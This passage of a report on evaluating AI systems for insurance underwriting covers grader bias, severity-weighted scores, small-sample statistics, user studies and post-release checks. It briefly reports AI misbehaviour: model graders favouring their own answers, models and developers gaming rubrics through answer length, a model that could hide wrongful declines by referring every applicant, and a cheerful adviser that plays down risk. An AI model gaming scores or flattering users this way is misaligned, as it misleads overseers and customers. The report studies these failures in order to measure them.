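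The formula is riskiest for comparing two models, because a grader may judge one more accurately than the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows this with biology exam questions on which Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One grader's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and correcting both models' scores with the same *d* and *f* put it 33 points behind.

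The grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones: *d* − *f* was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, compared with 0.85 in the Mayo study. The formula divides by this difference, so a small value magnifies any mistake. Another method, which starts from experts' verdicts on each model's own answers, put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, estimating it at about 15 points. An insurer should therefore measure *d* and *f* separately for each model and distrust any result when *d* − *f* is small.

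### Repeating the grading

A model grader can be consistent but wrong. In *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts*, Stadler, Bucichowski and colleagues (2026) had four older models score 122 summaries that medical students had written about fictional patients. Each model scored every summary five times on six criteria, under four prompts.

With the simplest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 gave nearly identical scores in all five runs, but those scores matched the experts' only 59% of the time. Adding scored examples with explanations raised agreement to 71%. Mistral Large was less consistent between runs but reached 77%, the best result in the study. The models usually agreed with the experts more on yes-no criteria than on criteria with three levels.

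The choice of statistic can also make a grader look more consistent than it is. The researchers calculated an intraclass correlation, where 1 means perfect consistency. The smallest model, Mistral 7B, scored at least 0.88, but the kappa between its runs was only 0.32 to 0.52. The correlation describes the average of five runs, which varies less than a single run. For an insurer that plans to grade each summary once, the agreement between single runs is the more relevant measure.

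### Favoring certain answers

Model graders tend to favor their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (*The Judge Is Not Impartial*, 2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it. For example, if the other seven ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it second, the bias is two places.

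All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other models did, by 1.22 places on average and by 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the rubric made little difference, and revealing the models' names slightly reduced the bias. GPT-5.6 Terra's bias appeared only in the rankings. It ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other models did but gave them lower scores, probably because it scored all answers harshly.

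Physicians haven't finished grading these answers, so a model that rated its own answers higher may sometimes have been right. But *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares model graders with both human labels and unrelated graders, also found that most graders favored models from their own family.

Graders don't always favor models from their own family. *MIRA* (2026), a medical benchmark, found no sign that its grader, GPT-5.4-mini, favored GPT-5.4. The grader used a checklist for part of the scoring, which leaves less room for preference than ranking whole answers. However, *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research that found family preference even in grading with rubrics.

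The assistant and the grader in the Mayo study both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Overall, the grader was about as lenient as the physicians, marking 71% of responses correct to their 72%. Still, a model that wrongly classes a drug as safe before surgery may give that advice as the assistant and mark it correct as the grader. An insurer would be safer with a grader from a different supplier.

Many graders also favor long answers. In Ansari and colleagues' study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average. Some of those answers may have been better because they contained more. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) avoids this problem by making answers longer without changing their meaning. The graders it tested, which handle images as well as text, were more sensitive to this padding than to the order of the answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 instead preferred shorter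 answers. An insurer can test its grader by adding sentences that don't change the meaning to some summaries and checking whether the scores change.

When a grader compares two summaries side by side, their order can affect which one wins. The insurer should run each comparison in both orders and count a win only if the same summary wins both times.

A financial example shows that a language model can overrate other models' work when grading it. Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026) built *FrontierFinance*, a benchmark in which models create spreadsheets to value companies or plan takeovers. It is different from the 220-question benchmark of the same name. Grading one spreadsheet by hand took more than 2.5 hours. A detailed rubric raised the correlation between the grades given by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and those given by humans from 0.20 to about 0.62.

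The grader still gave scores that were too high. Human graders gave GPT-5.4 an average of 70.9% and Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 61.8% on ten tasks, while the model grader gave them 87.5% and 83.0% on all 25. The sets of tasks differ, so the gaps are approximate, but the researchers also found that the grader consistently overrated the work when they compared its scores with the human ones. Correlation doesn't measure this, because a grader that added 20 points to all the human scores would still correlate perfectly with them. The human graders judged that six of Opus's ten spreadsheets would be quicker to rebuild than to fix, despite its high average from the model grader.

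### Why high agreement can hide serious failures

If 2% of summaries are wrong, a grader as good as Mayo's would agree with experts 94.5% of the time, which is less than the 98% agreement of a grader that approved every summary. Severe errors are even rarer, so missing all of them would hardly affect a grader's average agreement with experts.

Graders can also be weakest on the questions that matter most. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which five open models graded 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, the models matched clinicians' grades 97.6% of the time on whether an answer agreed with scientific consensus, but only 68.2% of the time on missing content and 70.0% on the extent of possible harm. These models are old, but an insurer should still check separately how often a grader agrees with clinicians about missing content.

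In the Mayo study, agreement was lowest in the rarest class, where the assistant had wrongly engaged with a question outside its scope. The grader identified 28 of these 33 cases (85%). Collaco and colleagues analyzed the 50 false alarms in detail but not the 35 missed errors, so it is unclear how many of the missed errors could have harmed a patient.

### Validating a grader

The insurer should start with a sample that contains many severe errors. It can create some by deleting the normal heart tests from correct summaries, but it should also include real errors, because planted ones may be easier to detect. The sample also needs several hundred correct summaries to measure the false-alarm rate. Underwriters should grade the sample without seeing the grading model's verdicts. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labeling form displayed the grading model's verdict,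 which the researchers acknowledge makes people more likely to agree with it.

Once the grader is in use, the insurer should send an underwriter every summary that the grader flags or grades with low confidence. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026), a paper on financial language models, recommends expert review when two graders disagree, instead of averaging their scores. A grader can also give a wrong grade with high confidence. Collaco and colleagues suggest letting high-confidence, low-risk cases through without review, but they leave testing this to future studies.

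In the example of 10,000 summaries, underwriters would review 709 and find 180 errors. The other 9,291 would still contain 20 errors, and checking 500 of those summaries at random would find about one. An underwriter should therefore read the file for any application where a mistake could be ruinous, even if the grader doesn't flag the summary.

The insurer should keep the same versions of the grader and the summarizing model where it can, and repeat the validation when either changes. It can test a new grader on the summaries experts have already labeled, but a new summarizing model makes different mistakes, so experts have to label some of its summaries.

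Suppose a new summarizing model cuts the error rate from 2% to 1%, but its style raises the grader's false-alarm rate from 5.4% to 6.4%. The flag rate rises from 7.1% to 7.2%. If the insurer still uses the old false-alarm rate in the formula, it will estimate the new model's error rate at 2.2% and may reject the better model.

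## Combining judgements into scores without hiding serious failures

Evaluators have to turn thousands of graders' judgments into a result a manager can act on. They usually average them, but an average can hide severe errors, as in the earlier example of missed emergencies. Suppose two systems each assess 1,000 insurance applications and get 950 right, so both are 95% accurate. System A makes 50 minor errors, such as misspelling a hospital's name, while System B makes 40 minor errors and wrongly declines 10 applicants.

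### Weighting errors by severity

A severity-weighted score gives each error a weight that reflects the harm it could do, then adds up the weights, so lower is better. If a minor error counts as 1 and a wrongful decline as 100, System A, with 50 minor errors, scores 50, and System B, with 40 minor errors and 10 wrongful declines, scores 40 + 10 × 100 = 1,040.

System A scores better than System B as long as a wrongful decline counts for more than a minor error. The exact weights matter when one system makes fewer but more serious errors than the other. Suppose System C makes 140 minor errors and no wrongful declines. It scores better than System B only if a wrongful decline counts for more than 10 minor errors.

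Published weights fall on both sides of that threshold. In NOHARM, the test of medical advice, Wu and colleagues count a severe harm 24 times as heavily as a mild one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as issuing refunds, and counts a high-severity rule violation only four times as heavily as a low-severity one.

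| Weight of a wrongful decline | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50 | 80 | 140 |
| 24 | 50 | 280 | 140 |
| 100 | 50 | 1,040 | 140 |

Neither team designed its weights for insurance. Wu and colleagues chose theirs because small changes to them hardly affected the ranking of models. This makes the ranking less arbitrary, but it doesn't show that 24 mild harms are as bad as one severe harm. That is a value judgment on which an insurer and its customers could reasonably disagree. The insurer should set its weights before it sees the results, then check whether other plausible weights would change the ranking.

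A weighted score can also give the same result for rare serious failures and frequent minor ones. Rabanser and colleagues calculate safety as 1 minus the probability of a violation times its average severity. An agent that commits a low-severity violation (0.25) in 4% of tasks scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.99, and so does an agent that commits a high-severity violation (1.0) in 1% of tasks. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging it with other qualities would hide rare catastrophes.

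The simplest remedy is to count severe errors separately. For example, a report could state that a model made 10 wrongful declines and 40 minor errors in 1,000 applications, and readers could apply their own weights. The count still depends on how the graders rated severity, so the report should also describe each severe error.

### What a test with no failures can prove

A count of zero severe errors is reassuring only if the test was large enough to find some. If a model makes a severe error in a share *p* of cases, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 300 cases without a severe error, an insurer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. It can't rule out a rate of 0.5%, because a model with that rate would still make no severe errors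 in 300 cases 22% of the time.

To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the insurer would need about 30,000 cases without a failure. At 15 minutes per case, underwriters would spend 7,500 hours grading them. If they found one failure, the insurer would need about 47,000 cases to support the same claim.

The insurer can make the test much smaller by focusing on serious files, which made up 1% of applications in the earlier example. If severe errors can occur only in those files, an overall rate of 1 in 10,000 equals a rate of 1 in 100 among the serious files, and 300 serious files without a failure are enough. The assumption needs checking, though, because a model could invent a serious illness in an ordinary file.

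Ruling out a high failure rate is easier than showing that a low one has improved. Suppose a supplier says an update has halved a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. A test of 520 cases would find no failures 59% of the time at the old rate and 77% of the time at the new one. An insurer that gave the supplier's claim even odds before the test should be only about 56% confident in it after seeing no failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a formula by which it would take about 4,600 cases without a failure to raise the odds to ten to one.

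The same 520 cases are much more informative about common failures. If the old rate were 1% and the new one 0.5%, a test without failures would move the odds from even to nearly 14 to 1 in favour of the new rate.

### Why repeated versions of a case add little evidence

These calculations assume that the cases are independent. The 960 responses in the ChatGPT Health study were not, because they came from 16 versions each of 60 vignettes. The effective sample size is the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate:

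effective size = *n* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of responses, *m* is the number of responses per case, and *ρ* is the correlation between responses to the same case. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, credits the divisor to the statistician Kish, who used it for surveys. If *ρ* were 0.9 in the ChatGPT Health study, the effective size would be 960 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.9), or about 66. If there had been no failures, the upper limit on the true failure rate would be 4.5% by the rule of three, compared with 0.3% for 960 independent cases.

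Writing more versions of each vignette would hardly help, because the effective size cannot exceed the number of vignettes divided by *ρ*, which is 60/0.9, or about 67. A thousand versions of each would add less than one effective case, while 60 new vignettes would double the effective size.

The 0.9 is only an illustration, but researchers have measured high correlations. Wu and colleagues found correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between versions of the same case, which makes their 1,100 items equivalent to about 116 to 183 independent ones. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, found a lower correlation of 0.26, but its 2,400 answers to 120 prompts were still equivalent to only 407 independent ones.

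The same problem affects repeated grading. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times and found that the ten ratings were equivalent to only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ratings. An insurer that averages ten verdicts from the same model grader gets little more information than from one.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes clustered standard errors, which adjust a score's uncertainty when some questions are related. If every case has the same number of versions, an evaluator can get much the same result by averaging the scores for each case and calculating the uncertainty from those averages. When two models are tested on the same cases, the evaluator should compare them case by case. This usually makes the result more precise, because a hard case tends to lower both models' scores.

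### Whether every run succeeds

Running a system repeatedly on the same task says little about how it will handle new cases, but shows how reliably it can repeat a success. Evaluators measure this with pass^k, the chance that all *k* runs of a task succeed. It works like strict accuracy, except that every run uses the same input.

Suppose a system succeeds in 90% of runs. If its errors are independent, the chance that it succeeds in all eight runs of a task (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or 43%. If it always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the other 10%, pass^8 is 90%. A smaller drop from the single-run success rate to pass^8 therefore indicates that errors repeat more on the same tasks.

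In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, the developers ran two models up to four times on the UNDERWRITE tasks and found a drop in correctness of roughly 20%. They don't specify whether this means 20 percentage points or a fifth of the original score, so the last column gives both:

| Model | One run | All four runs, if errors were independent | All four runs, after a 20% drop |
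|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83% | 48% | 63% or 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90% | 66% | 70% or 72% |

GPT-5 did much better over four runs than it would have if its errors had been independent, so many of its failures must have repeated on the same tasks. Some didn't repeat, because its score still dropped. The evidence for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is weaker, because the gap is only a few points and may not be real given that the figures are approximate.

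An insurer can find repeated failures by testing the model, then send similar files to an underwriter. Scattered failures are harder to predict, but running the model twice on each file and comparing the results will expose many of them.

Newer models differ greatly in this respect. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as updating an auto insurance claim, and checked whether the company's records ended up correct.

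| Model | Average success per run | Tasks always right | Tasks sometimes right | Tasks never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher average than GPT-6 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time on nearly three times as many tasks. Kimi-K3 succeeded at least once on 94% of the tasks, more than any other model, but every time on only 13%. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 94%, even though a customer gets one run rather than the best of 20. Some of the inconsistency may come from the test, because another model played the customer and its replies could also vary.

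Averages can hide inconsistency across repeated runs. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that of the 24 tasks that succeeded at least once, only 12 succeeded every time. Yet the average score barely changed between runs, because improvements on some tasks canceled out declines on others.

### When the score becomes the target

Developers who know how a score works can raise it without making the text more useful. With many rubrics, the easiest way is to write more. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers to 406 clinical scenarios. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters, and Qwen3.8-Max's from about 820 to 2,520. Both models scored higher when they wrote more, and although some of the extra points were probably deserved, the models' medical knowledge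 hadn't changed.

Length also affected the ranking of KMed-31B, the medical model in the *KMed-31B Technical Report*. Without a reasoning stage, it had the highest score in the comparison, 41.87, on HealthBench Hard, a difficult set of health conversations. Its answers averaged about 4,100 characters, while GPT-5.6 Sol's averaged 1,700. After an adjustment for length, KMed-31B's score fell to 25.25, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 41.21 and Claude Opus 5 at 31.97.

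Developers can also tune a system to a length penalty. *MDIA* (2026) describes a diagnostic system that was given instructions about length to suit HealthBench Professional's penalty, and its average answer shrank from 4,383 to 2,789 characters. Answers under 2,000 characters had scored worst because they left out points on the rubric, so an intermediate length scored best, though it may not be the best length for a doctor.

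Training on rubrics doesn't always make answers longer. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), it cut the average answer from 683 tokens to 364, though the researchers warn that a model could still learn other shortcuts. Wu and colleagues found that a length penalty hardly changed the ranking of models in NOHARM. An evaluator therefore has to check each test for a bias towards longer answers.

An insurer's own measures can fail in the same way. A model can cut wrongful declines to zero by referring every applicant to a senior underwriter. The share of conversations that end normally would also be misleading, because 85% of failed attempts in Li and colleagues' study ended with a reply that looked complete.

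One defense is to pair each score with another that gets worse when a model takes the obvious shortcut. The insurer could report wrongful declines alongside the referral rate, and how much a summary covers alongside its length. Someone should also read a sample of outputs whenever a score rises sharply.

### Why scores are still worth having

Without scores, an insurer would have to rely on the impressions of the people who use the system. If a model makes a severe error in 1% of its summaries, an underwriter who reads 20 has an 82% chance of seeing no severe errors, and may conclude that the model is safe. A colleague who sees one in 20 may conclude that it fails 5% of the time. Twenty summaries are too few to judge from, and a count over several hundred files would give a more accurate estimate.

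Scores also reveal changes too gradual or scattered for anyone to notice. Suppose an insurer runs the same 500 test files every quarter, and the number of summaries with an omission rises from 10 to 25. Chance alone would produce a change that large only about 1% of the time. In daily work, the extra omissions would be spread among many underwriters, and each might see only one or two.

Comparisons over longer periods need numbers even more. Rabanser and colleagues measured 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy, which nobody could have learned from reading individual outputs.

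Kaur also argues that benchmarks shouldn't be dismissed just because they can't detect rare disasters. If a model passes all 299 independent cases in a benchmark, a failure rate of 1% or more can be ruled out with 95% confidence, and many of the errors that harm insurance customers may be at least that common.

### A one-page report

The following format keeps the benefits of numbers without combining them into a single score. It shows invented results for the final test set described earlier, which has 60 serious files and 100 ordinary ones. The evaluator ran each file five times and counted the file as having a severe error if any run contained one.

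| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Summaries for income protection underwriters, with the exact versions of the model and its instructions |
| Serious files (60) | 51 without errors, 7 with minor errors only, 2 with a severe error |
| Ordinary files (100) | 90 without errors, 10 with minor errors only, none with a severe error |
| Severe error, file 17 | Left out normal heart tests in 5 of 5 runs; could lead to an unjustified exclusion |
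| Severe error, file 43 | Described a repaid loan as unpaid in 1 of 5 runs; could lead to a wrongful decline |
| Stability | Same recommendation in all five runs for 148 of 160 files; moving the loan history changed 9% of recommendations, compared with 4% for identical text |
| Uncertainty | The true share with a severe error could be as high as 10% of serious files and 3% of ordinary files |
| Not tested | Handwritten notes, files in other languages |

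Listing the severe errors separately helps the insurer decide what to do about each. The error in file 17 happens every time, so the developers can reproduce it and test a fix. The error in file 43 appeared in one run of five, so a single-run test would have had an 80% chance of missing it.

The uncertainty row is based on 160 files, not 800 runs. Serious files make up only 1% of the insurer's everyday work, so its overall rate of severe errors depends mostly on the ordinary files. None of the 100 ordinary files had a severe error, but that doesn't rule out a true rate of 3%, which would mean about 300 affected applicants in every 10,000. To rule that out, the insurer needs to test more ordinary files, since rerunning the same ones would add almost no information.

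## Testing with users and checking the system after release

A summary can pass every test of its text and still lead to a wrong decision, because its effect depends on the person using it. An underwriter might ask a model about the 46-year-old applicant and forget to mention that the policy is for income protection. She might read "refer if the heart tests weren't done" as "refer". She might accept a bad recommendation without opening the file, or dismiss a good warning because the last ten were trivial. To find out how often these mistakes happen, an evaluator has to watch real people use the system.

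### Members of the public with a chatbot

In a 2026 poll cited by Hua and colleagues, 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this use of LLMs with 1,298 people in the UK. They registered the design and analysis plan before collecting data. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the illness were their own. They then chose a service, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. Three doctors had agreed on the right service for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

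The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
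| Model named one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% | At most 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right service | At most 44.2% | At most 44.2% | At most 44.2% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which means it named one at most about 48% of the time. The two groups did about equally well at choosing a service.

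The table shows losses at two points. The models named a relevant condition less often in conversation than when they had the whole scenario, partly because people left things out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that lacked necessary facts. The user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

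The second loss came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition, because participants often left it out of their answer. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average and only 34% of them were relevant, so people with no medical training had to pick out the right one. The scoring exaggerates this loss somewhat, because one relevant condition was enough for a correct answer and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, which gave them fewer chances than the models.

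Better communication wouldn't have fixed the choice of service, because the models alone chose correctly only 56% of the time on average.

Tests without real users would have missed most of this. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did poorly on different scenarios. UNDERWRITE, the insurance benchmark described earlier, also uses a model to play the underwriter, so its scores may not predict the results an insurer's own staff would get.

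### Newer models

The conversations date from August to October 2024, and all three models are now obsolete. In Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won’t make you better at diagnosing yourself*, one of the researchers responds that triage studies of newer versions suggest the same problems remain. Those studies are weaker evidence if they had no human users. The ChatGPT Health study, for example, used written vignettes, so it can't show whether people have become better at describing their symptoms or following the answer.

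Other recent work comes closer to testing with real users. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026. In some runs, a simulated patient answered only the questions the model asked, because a fixed script reveals the decisive facts even if the model never asks for them. The patient also said something unsafe at set points, to test whether the model would correct it. An insurer could similarly have a tester write "so I'll exclude heart conditions, then" after reading a summary. But the patients were still simulated. A randomized trial described by Syfrah is designed to test real users directly, by comparing people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine.

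*Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that physicians watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. By the rule of three, finding no stops in 98 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate as high as about 3%.

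### When experts trust a wrong answer

Professionals can judge an answer better than patients can, but they sometimes give up correct decisions when a model disagrees. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a model's help. They corrected 64.3% of their wrong answers when the model was right, but abandoned 35.4% of their right answers when the model was wrong.

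Physicians were more likely to trust a model's answer, whether right or wrong, when they judged that at least one cited source supported it. They adopted correct advice 77% of the time when they saw such support, compared with 34% when they didn't. They resisted wrong advice 35% of the time when they saw support, compared with 92% when they didn't. The citations may not have caused all of this difference, since a physician who already finds an answer convincing may be more inclined to think that the source supports it.

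Many summarization tools link each statement to a page of the file. For the 46-year-old applicant, a link from "chest pain" to the emergency department's letter would make the summary look well supported, but it would not reveal the normal test results on the next page.

An insurer can measure reliance in the same way. Suppose underwriters decide 100 files on their own, then see the model's recommendation and decide again:

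| First decision | Model's recommendation | Files | Final decision right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 | 72 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong | Right | 15 | 9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

Accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, so the tool helps overall. But the underwriters changed four of the eight correct decisions that the model disputed to wrong ones, and those four applicants would have been better off without the tool. If the four errors are wrongful declines and the nine corrections are small changes in price, the insurer may not want the tool in this form. Underwriters who decide alone first are probably also more independent than they would be in daily work, where they see the summary before anything else.

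### Investors who preferred the worse adviser

Asking users whether they like a system is a poor substitute for these tests. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, recruited 64 people to play investors with given preferences, such as steady dividends. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, asked about their preferences and then discussed four stocks with them. Participants ranked the stocks, and the researchers used a rank correlation to compare their ranking with one based on a financial expert's scores. The correlation is 1 for the same order, 0 for no relationship and −1 for the reverse order. With four stocks, swapping two adjacent stocks in a matching ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.8.

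Half the participants compared an adviser that knew their preferences with one that didn't. The correlation between which stocks they preferred and how well those stocks suited them averaged 0.31 with the informed adviser and 0.11 with the uninformed one. With the informed adviser, it was 0.48 when the adviser had understood more than half of the investor's preferences and −0.23 when it hadn't, which means that people in the second group tended to prefer less suitable stocks. Yet participants rated the two advisers similarly on six of seven questions, including trust and satisfaction. The ratings differed only on whether the adviser provided the financial knowledge they needed.

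The other half compared two personalities. A cheerful, outgoing adviser led to worse rankings than a careful, reserved one (0.12 compared with 0.26). But participants were more willing to use the cheerful one (5.46 compared with 4.89 on a seven-point scale) and reported slightly higher satisfaction with it. With only 31 participants, the differences in rankings and satisfaction could easily be due to chance.

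In the transcripts, the cheerful adviser used more positive words and tended to overlook serious drawbacks, while the careful one expressed more doubt, which may explain the preference. A bank that tuned its adviser to win higher ratings could therefore end up with one that plays down risk. A current model would probably understand investors better than Llama 3.1 8B did, but customers would still have trouble judging advice on a subject they know little about.

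### A second opinion during real visits

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Kenya, has tested a tool called AI Consult, which runs on GPT-4o, in everyday care. The tool checks a clinician's notes during the visit, but the clinician still makes every decision. AI Consult shows green for no concerns, yellow for a concern the clinician can choose to read, and red for a serious problem the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

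*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics, where Penda had randomly given about half the clinicians AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. In the main period of the study, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment.

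These are relative reductions. The researchers report one fewer treatment error for every 13.9 visits, which implies that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%. Errors were still very common by the panel's standards, but two physicians who reviewed the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, with kappas from 0.22 to 0.29. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

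The panel also saw only the notes. A tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes can raise such ratings without changing what happens to patients, so the natural next step was a trial that measured patient outcomes.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, ran that trial in 16 Penda clinics with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients. They counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't.

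After adjusting for the clinic and the clinician, the researchers found an odds ratio of 0.77 in favor of the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The raw percentages favored the other group, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At the largest clinic, 1,088 patients were in the tool's group and 401 in the other. Neither result is strong evidence of a difference. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a modest one, up to about 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients.

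The notes did improve, as in the earlier study, and some benefits may have been too rare or slow to appear in 14 days. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinician who credits AI Consult with helping her find a baby's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

The result may also have been weak because clinicians often didn't act on the advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 of the trial's red alerts and judged 918 of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 42 unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' response was unjustified in 716 cases.

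Korom and colleagues had encountered the same problem. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, whether or not the clinician could see the alerts. Penda then made the tool more reliable, coached its clinicians and showed them how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to about 20% among clinicians with the tool. The later trial added no incentives to use the tool. An insurer that tests only the quality of its warnings could therefore greatly overestimate their effect.

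### Checks after release

User tests can't cover everything that happens later. Customers change, suppliers update their models, and staff who read the file carefully in the first month may stop doing so by the sixth. An insurer needs several checks, because each misses something:

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of files | The overall error rate | Rare disasters |
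| Extra sample of serious files | Errors that could do the most harm | New problems in ordinary files |
| Complaints and overturned decisions | Errors nobody thought to test for | Errors the customer never noticed |
| How often underwriters open the file | Growing reliance on the summary | Whether they read what they open |
| Fixed test files, rerun after every change | Faults in a new model or prompt | Kinds of file the test set lacks |

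Penda's early checks are a useful example. Before expanding the first version of AI Consult, its quality team reviewed 100 random cases, comparing the notes before and after the advice. The team rated none of the 99 usable cases harmful, which is consistent with a true rate of harmful cases of up to about 3%. Any employee could also report a safety concern, and reviewers considered whether the tool had caused the harm, failed to prevent it, or given a warning that the clinician missed or ignored. An insurer should sort its reports the same way, because a bad summary and an ignored warning need different remedies.

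Penda also ran the tool in "shadow mode", in which the model produced alerts that clinicians couldn't see. An insurer can do this with a new model or prompt. After the new version passes the fixed tests, it summarizes real applications for a few weeks while underwriters continue to see the old version's summaries. Reviewers compare the two sets of summaries and concentrate on the files where the recommendations differ.

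Some faults appear only in real use. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the alerts arrived too late to be useful because so many people were using the system at once. During the trial, a configuration error briefly gave the tool to some clinicians who weren't supposed to have it. An insurer should therefore record which model, prompt and settings produced each summary, or it won't be able to find the affected customers after a mistake.

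### How many files to review each month

Suppose 0.5% of an insurer's summaries contain a severe error, and the insurer wants to know within a month if the rate has doubled to 1%. It wants about an 80% chance of detecting the change and will accept a false alarm in at most 5% of normal months. Assume that the insurer knows the old rate well and picks files at random, that its reviewers catch every severe error, and that errors in different files are independent.

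An organization needs to review about 1,800 files a month to detect a rise in its severe error rate from 0.5% to 1%. It would expect 9 severe errors a month at the old rate and 18 at the new one. If it raises an alarm at 15 or more, it will get a false alarm in about 4% of months at the old rate and detect the doubled rate in about 79% of months.

| Files reviewed a month | Expected at 0.5% | Expected at 1% |
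|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 300 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1,800 | 9 | 18 |

A review of 100 files is far too small, because finding one severe error would be unsurprising at either rate. If the insurer has to estimate the old rate from the previous month's sample, it needs about 3,700 files from each month. If the old rate is known but reviewers catch only 80% of severe errors, the required sample rises from 1,800 files to 2,250.

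At 15 minutes a file, reviewing 1,800 files takes 450 hours, or about a month's work for three full-time underwriters. The insurer could review 300 files a month and combine the results, but collecting the same evidence would take six months. As in testing before release, it is better to focus on the files where errors are most common. Suppose half of all severe errors occur in the longest tenth of files, so that the severe error rate in those files is 2.5%. The insurer could detect a doubling to 5% by reviewing about 360 of them, which would take 90 hours. It would still need to review a smaller random sample of the other files, even if a model grader had flagged none of them.

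### Why overturned decisions understate errors

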